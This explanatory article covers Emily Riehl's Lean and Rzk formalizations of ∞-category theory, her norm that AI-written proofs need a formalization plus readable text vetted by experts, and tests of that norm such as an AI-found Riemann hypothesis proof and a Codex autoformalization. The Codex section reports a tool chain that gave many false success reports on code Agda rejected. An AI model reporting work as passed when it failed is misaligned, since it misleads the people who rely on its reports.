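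Colimits of categories are awkward because gluing creates new arrows. If a category has two objects and one arrow between them, gluing the objects together makes the arrow end where it starts, so one can follow it any number of times. The result has one object and an arrow for every natural number. As far as Carneiro and Riehl know, nobody had previously formalized in any proof assistant a proof that all such colimits exist.

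Riehl and Verity's book covers the nerve and its adjoint in less than a page. In *Formalizing invisible mathematics*, Riehl says that the formal version took her and Carneiro three months of part-time work. Getting the code into Mathlib took about six months more, through review and revision of 2,240 lines in seven submissions. Those months went into turning a proof that Lean already accepted into code that other people could build on. Much of that work fell to Riou, who reviewed the code.

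Riehl calls what fills the gap "invisible mathematics", meaning mathematics that does not appear in a written proof but does appear when someone formalizes it. Equality of functors is an example. On paper, two functors F and G are equal if they agree on all objects and all arrows. But F sends an arrow from X to Y to an arrow from FX to FY, and G sends it to one from GX to GY. In Lean these two arrows belong to different types, even when one has proofs that FX = GX and FY = GY, so an equation between them is meaningless until one uses those proofs to convert one arrow to the other's type. The problem came up repeatedly in the construction.

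Another step extended a map of points and edges to a map that also covers triangles. An expert would define the map on triangles and check that it respects their edges and the triangles that are really just edges or points. Mathlib did not have the theory that justifies stopping there, so Carneiro and Riehl checked compatibility with all 31 order-preserving maps among the ordered sets with one, two and three elements. They did this essentially by hand, in nine cases, one for each choice of source and target. During the review, Riou supplied tools that cut the cases to four, though Riehl thinks there should have been two.

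Size was also a nuisance. A category of all categories can lead to paradox, so careful authors sort collections into levels, while most others dismiss the problem in a footnote. Lean requires these levels. Riehl admits she is embarrassed by how poorly she understands their consequences and frustrated by how often they distract her from the task at hand. But she finds formalization extremely helpful when a paper proof is missing steps because the writer was not thinking clearly.

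The nine months in Lean and the five weeks in Rzk are hard to compare because the two projects had different aims. The Lean theorem is about ordinary categories and is part of a general-purpose library with strict standards. Its nine months also include months of review, while the Rzk figure includes no such period. The comparison still supports the narrower point that a suitable language can remove work that a general one leaves to the user.

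Contributors have since filled in more of the plan. Mathlib now contains a 2-category of quasi-categories, so its existing theorems about adjunctions in any 2-category apply to ∞-categories too. In July 2025, McKoen announced in *Functor quasi-categories are formalized* a complete proof that the functors between two quasi-categories form a quasi-category, which the axioms for an ∞-cosmos require. Riehl called it "a huge accomplishment". It became his thesis, *A Formalization of Functor Quasi-Categories in Lean 4* (McKoen 2026). *Unbiasing symmetric monoidal categories in Lean* (March 2026) still described the ∞-cosmos formalization as ongoing. In her lecture to type theorists that year, Riehl said the ∞-categorical Yoneda lemma was out of scope in Lean "for the foreseeable future".

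That forecast may soon be out of date. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that AI has made it possible for mathematicians to verify their own papers in Lean, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. Kevin Buzzard, who published the post on his blog that November, suspects he would not have believed it in 2024, the year Carneiro and Riehl began. The three months they spent are a poor guide to how long the same proof would take today. But faster writing also gives reviewers more to read.

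### Proofs for beginners

Riehl brought proof assistants into a beginners' course before she formalized any ∞-category theory. In spring 2019 she started an introduction to proofs at Johns Hopkins that covered mostly standard material, including truth tables, and spent a week on constructive mathematics and the proof assistant Rocq. She rewrote the lectures for the following fall around a textbook by Clive Newstead, whose PhD was on type theory. The book replaces truth tables with rules for proving and using each kind of statement. For example, one proves "P and Q" by proving both, and uses "P or Q" by showing that the desired conclusion follows from P and also from Q.

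In fall 2025 Riehl taught an experimental introduction to proofs in informal dependent type theory, using Lean. She illustrates the approach with a construction that students could meet early on, which gives them both a fact about functions and a law of logic. Given a function from A to C and another from B to C, one can combine them into a function from the disjoint union A + B to C by checking which part an element comes from and applying the matching function. If A and B are propositions and C is the type with no elements, which stands for falsehood, then a function from A to C is a proof that A is false. The same construction therefore proves that if A and B are both false, so is "A or B".

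The approach also shows them which laws need an additional axiom, such as the law of excluded middle. For example, these rules alone do not turn a proof that "P and Q" is false into a proof that one of the two is false, because nothing indicates which one.

Riehl is unsure how well such a course would fit with the rest of a mathematics degree. She asks whether its terminology could match the terms students meet later, and how to avoid alienating set theorists and logicians. The exercises became the *Reintroduction to Proofs* game, which anyone can play online. Players prove a statement at each level, and Lean checks their proofs. Developers are now working on a similar game for Rzk, about the Yoneda lemma.

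## What does she ask of proofs produced by AI, and how has she tested AI herself?

Riehl is a journal editor in a subfield where papers tend to be long, technical and hard to referee, and by 2025 she was "extremely concerned" about AI-written proofs. In a talk that year, *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, she proposed a rule for when mathematicians should accept an AI-written text as a proof. Her argument starts from the observation that human mathematicians check one another's work less thoroughly than outsiders might think.

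### How wrong proofs survive

Journal referees are supposed to find a paper's errors before publication, but Riehl says that in practice readers find them eventually, if the paper has enough readers. It also helps that mathematicians are careful about claiming to have a proof. She thinks the system mostly works, and calls the profession's standards "overwhelmingly reliable". The failures she describes involve technical arguments that hardly anyone wanted to check.

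In *Prospects for Computer Formalization of Infinite-Dimensional Category Theory*, Riehl discusses an example from her own field, a paper in which Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky claimed to prove Alexander Grothendieck's homotopy hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, spaces considered up to deformation are equivalent to ∞-groupoids. Kapranov and Voevodsky thought strict groupoids, in which composition obeys exact equations, were enough. By Riehl's count, their paper makes 15 statements and gives eight proofs, five of them short and "obvious".

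In 1998 Carlos Simpson showed that strict groupoids cannot describe the ordinary sphere, even if one ignores everything above dimension three. Two ways of wrapping a sheet around the sphere can switch order by sliding past each other, and the sliding carries three-dimensional information. In a strict groupoid the two orders are exactly equal, so there is no sliding to record. Simpson's result contradicted the last corollary of the earlier paper but didn't identify a specific mistake, and until the fall of 2013 Voevodsky remained sure that he and Kapranov were right.

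Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, also found a mistake in his own work on motives, a branch of algebraic geometry. He concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles correct arguments. Peter Scholze, another Fields medalist, doubted one of his own proofs in condensed mathematics, a framework for objects that are both algebraic and topological. Study groups around the world were reading the theory, but as far as he knew, all of them had stopped before that proof. In December 2020 he challenged Lean users to formalize it. Six months later they had verified the part he was unsure about, and they finished the rest just over a year after that.

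Checking in Lean confirmed the proof that Scholze had doubted. Voevodsky found the mistake in his work on motives without a proof assistant, and that mistake was one reason he wanted one. These two cases show that a good reputation can stand in for checking, though they don't indicate how often published proofs are wrong. An AI system has no comparable reputation to lose. In Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026), broadcast that March, Riehl said that mathematicians have a strong norm against posting a proof online unless they believe it. She said that language models have no beliefs and are "completely untrustworthy", so mathematicians should demand more of an AI's proof than of a person's.

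### Text that looks right

Riehl's simplest example of an AI error in the 2025 talk came from a student preparing for her linear algebra exam. The student had asked Google's Gemini whether the orthogonal matrices, those whose transpose is their inverse, form a subspace of the space of all square matrices. A subspace must contain the zero matrix, and adding two of its members or multiplying one by a number must give another member. Gemini defined both terms correctly but answered that orthogonal matrices meet all of these conditions, when in fact they meet none. The zero matrix has no inverse, so it is not orthogonal. The identity matrix I is orthogonal, but I + I, or 2 times I, is not, because its transpose is 2I and its inverse is half of I.

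Riehl also showed a clearly written AI argument that reached a false conclusion because of one subtle error, the kind of optimistic mistake that people also make. She said that much of the mathematics written by the best models was pretty good and that "all of it looks good".

The Gemini example is now out of date, and so is her caveat that language models get even the simplest numerical calculations wrong. Within a year of the talk, AI systems were settling famous open problems. The warning about subtle errors has held up better. The mathematician Daniel Litt, her fellow guest on Science Friday, had counted about 12 preprints from September 2025 that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a problem with a $1 million prize, and judged 11 of them to be AI-generated nonsense. Much stronger models still make mistakes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some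 Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

Riehl also took her concerns to general readers in a Scientific American essay, "AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed", written after Google's and OpenAI's models reached gold-medal standard in the 2025 Olympiad. According to the summary above the essay, how the models got their answers "reminds us why we still need people doing math". Riehl also lists an Expert Voices column for the journal Science and a related podcast discussion on why mathematics is hard for mathematicians too.

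### The proposed norm

The rule Riehl proposed in the talk covers original mathematics produced by an AI system. Such a text would not count as a proof unless it met two conditions:

- It pairs a natural-language text with a computer formalization of all definitions, theorems and proofs.
- The proof assistant has accepted the formalization, and human expert referees have vetted both the formalization and the text.

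The experts are still needed after the computer has accepted the proof. As Riehl said in a companion talk, *Can machines think logically?*, a proof assistant checks the logic, but its user must verify that the definitions and theorem statements are the intended ones. Xena gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. A version stated for all natural numbers compiles in Lean, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

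That error is easy to spot, and a false statement cannot be proved. A true statement that is weaker than the advertised one is more of a problem. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw a paper alongside accepted Lean code could easily assume that the code covered the paper. Riehl's word "all" rules out this gap, provided that someone compares the code with the paper.

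### Labor, understanding and relevance

In the same talk, Riehl conceded several objections. She called formalization "very much a minority point of view" and estimated that most departments have few if any mathematicians working on it. She also said that even early adopters found proof assistants too hard to use for most day-to-day proof writing, and that some subfields may need new foundations first.

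Formalizing proofs took considerable labor. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. After four years, 12 referees were 99% certain it was right but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales then started a project to formalize the proof, which took 11 years and led to a paper with 22 authors. On a smaller scale, Riehl and Carneiro needed 18 pages to explain how they had formalized less than a page of the book she wrote with Verity.

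She replied that the delay is worth it. High standards will "frustrate near term progress" but should make AI more reliable in the long run, in mathematics and beyond. She also predicted that AI would make proof assistants much easier to use, which happened faster than she seems to have expected. In the talk she cited Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, launched in 2024, as an example of monumental human effort. By November 2026, according to Xena, Anthropic had formalized a proof in 13 million lines of Lean. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory trying to compile it, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores. The effort of writing formal proofs is now a much weaker objection to the norm, but the effort of inspecting them still counts against it.

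Riehl takes the worry about understanding more seriously. She quotes Henri Poincaré, who called mathematics the art of giving the same name to different things, and grants that the extra rigor runs counter to this view. Her answer is mostly personal. She finds the pedantry of formalization frustrating but "unexpectedly seductive", because the computer rejects anything she writes when she isn't thinking clearly, which makes it easier to concentrate. But mathematicians get this benefit only if they write the formal proof themselves, not if an AI system writes it for them.

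Category theorists argued about the norm that November in an online forum thread, later archived as Blanchard (2025), *Emily Riehl, proof validation of AI-generated math*. Kevin Carlson liked the proposal but feared that correctness would soon be the easy part. He wrote that it is much harder to verify that a result matters, and that readers ask why they should care before they ask whether a proof is right. Blanchard replied that Riehl's norm requires human referees to vet the whole package, so it probably covers relevance too. That reading is generous, since her wording doesn't mention importance, but she does care about it. On Science Friday she said that deciding which theorems are worth proving is what really drives the field forward, and that she hadn't yet seen an AI do it.

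John Baez, another category theorist, objected to the whole enterprise. He finds computer syntax dull, thinks important mistakes get caught eventually, and expects that if universities and journals start to reward formal proofs, people will generate huge numbers of rigorous proofs of boring results. His last concern is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. Riehl's norm is less vulnerable to this than a reward for formal proofs, because it is only a minimum requirement, but it would still leave referees with a great deal to read.

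Blanchard also raised the practical difficulty of deciding whether an AI wrote a given text. Matteo Capucci thought the question might not matter for long, because journals would come to expect formalization from everyone. Baez, who is retired, called that scenario dystopian and was glad it wouldn't affect him.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

A year later, there was a much harder case for the norm than any in Riehl's talk. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of the prime numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean but, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved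 math's most famous problem*, no traditional paper in English.

Riehl does not seem to have commented publicly on this proof, but one can apply her wording to it. The proof satisfies the formal half very well. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), posted the next day, certifies both the statement and the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted an exported copy of the proof.

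Someone can also cheat by declaring what a proof needs as a new axiom. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checkers themselves could still be flawed. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found a spate of bugs in Lean's core checker and others that year because AI models had become so good at finding them. Breitner had just written a new checker, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and it accepted Alpöge's proof too.

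Experts have vetted the statement of the formalization, and several programs have checked the rest, but nobody has read it all. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that reading 17 million lines would take one person more than 13 working years. If vetting means reading every line, no proof of this size could pass, so the only workable interpretation of "vetted" is that experts check the definitions and statements and programs check the rest.

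Alpöge's release lacks the natural-language half, so it fails Riehl's norm even though the theorem is proved. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said he had withheld a draft of more than 250,000 pages because it was unreadable "slop", then admitted that the number was a joke and the draft was about 60,000 pages long.

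Some people would welcome that verdict. Cutts recalls the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg saying a year earlier that he wouldn't count a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable, so that a reader can check it without trusting anyone. But the norm uses the word "proof" to cover both certifying that a theorem is true and giving mathematicians an argument they can learn from. When Riehl gave her talk, mathematicians could not rely on an unformalized AI text for either, so there was little reason to separate them. Alpöge's code certifies the theorem as well as anything in mathematics could, but so far it gives mathematicians almost nothing to learn from. McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard in *After the heroes* as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

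Adding prose to a formal proof does not necessarily help readers learn from it. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) notes that OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, came with a conventional written proof as well as a Lean one. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page manuscript was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans". Riehl's norm calls for a natural-language text but leaves it to referees to insist on a good one.

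She made this clearer in March, when she told Science Friday that mathematicians would not be satisfied with an oracle that could identify which theorems are true, and would look for another proof that explains more. She said an AI that produces a large proof nobody can follow "has not finished its job". Litt was less concerned, and saw no reason why a system able to prove a great theorem shouldn't also be able to explain it well.

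### Three weeks with Codex

In the forum debate, Michael Shulman, Riehl's coauthor on simplicial type theory, was skeptical that AI would find interesting mathematics by itself, but more hopeful that it could translate proofs written by people into formal ones. In June 2026 Riehl tried this with Daniel Carranza, Chunyi Liu and Egbert Rijke. The three mathematicians had never used a coding agent, so Liu joined from a Johns Hopkins data science institute to help. Carranza, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Autoformalizing the Calculation of π₃(S²)*.

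They wanted to know whether Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could formalize a substantial theorem in homotopy type theory, which offers much less training data than Mathlib, and whether one can do this responsibly, in a way that helps the library it relies on. The library was agda-unimath, which has more than 3,000 Agda files. Before starting, they asked on its Discord server whether anyone was already working on the theorem, so as not to undercut them. People would write the prompts but none of the code.

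The theorem, π₃(S²) ≅ ℤ, classifies the maps from the three-dimensional sphere S³ to the ordinary sphere S². Up to deformation, there is one for each integer. The integer 1 corresponds to the Hopf fibration, which sends a whole circle in S³ to each point of S². The proof moves the question down to the circle in steps:

π₃(S²) ≅ π₃(S³) ≅ π₂(S²) ≅ π₁(S¹) ≅ ℤ.

The first and third steps use a long exact sequence, which relates the groups of the three spaces in the Hopf fibration. The circle's groups vanish above dimension one, so π₃(S³) and π₃(S²) must be the same. The second step uses Freudenthal's suspension theorem, which compares a space with the space made by stretching it between two poles. The last step, which counts how many times a loop winds around the circle, was already in the library.

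Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned an email of Riehl's into a plan with 35 ingredients, 11 of them missing from the library. It also found that one of the library's definitions is off by one, so that its group number 2 is really π₃. Codex's plan missed this and used group number 3, which is π₄(S²). That group has only two elements, so Codex would have been trying to prove something false. The team used Claude Code's plan.

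Codex often got stuck, for example on the "join" of two spaces, which is formed by drawing a line segment from every point of one to every point of the other. Joining a pair of points to another pair gives a circle, and each further pair raises the dimension by one. S³ is therefore ((2∗2)∗2)∗2, where 2 stands for a pair of points, while the Hopf fibration produces (2∗2)∗(2∗2). On paper, one just moves the brackets. In Agda, this invisible mathematics took 7,436 lines and was the hardest part of the project. Two approaches failed before she told Codex to look at how Coq-HoTT, a library for Rocq, had done it.

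The same advice had already helped Codex when it struggled with the long exact sequence. Codex then proved the Blakers–Massey theorem, which implies Freudenthal's, in about seven hours of repeated prompting, using Coq-HoTT as its main guide. It completed the main theorem on June 25, which was 22 days after the start.

A server connecting Codex to Agda could report success on code that Agda rejects. The session logs contain 711 calls to this server and 290 instances of misleading behavior, including 70 replies that reported success while containing an error message. The team had noticed the problem beforehand and written a short script that ran Agda directly, and they counted nothing as proved until the script accepted it. They made no controlled comparison, so they can't say how much the server helped.

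The result was 31,464 lines long, about 28,000 of them code. Riehl's recorded use was about 2.08 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, and cost $1,750. These figures exclude the first six days, when the team accidentally used a free account. OpenAI donated the credits through a US defense research program that also funds three of the authors.

Carranza and colleagues give other people much of the credit for Codex's success. They had expected Codex to rely on the library and on a clear textbook account of the proof, but not to depend so heavily on Coq-HoTT, where Shulman and Dan Christensen had formalized the three hardest parts. They now believe that its success was "predicated on the fact that humans have done this before". With only one run, nobody can tell whether Codex would have succeeded without that help, given more time. They conclude, more modestly, that it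 can translate formal proofs from one library to another. That would be valuable in itself, because incompatible libraries have long been a nuisance to people who formalize mathematics.

They do not consider the project finished, because they think an autoformalization should contribute to the library it used. They cite an incident in which an AI project built on a human-led formalization and took credit for it while contributing little usable code. Their own code is correct, but by their account it is poorly explained, "far too verbose" and not yet fit to submit. They plan to review it themselves, then offer it in pieces to the maintainers of agda-unimath and help referee it.
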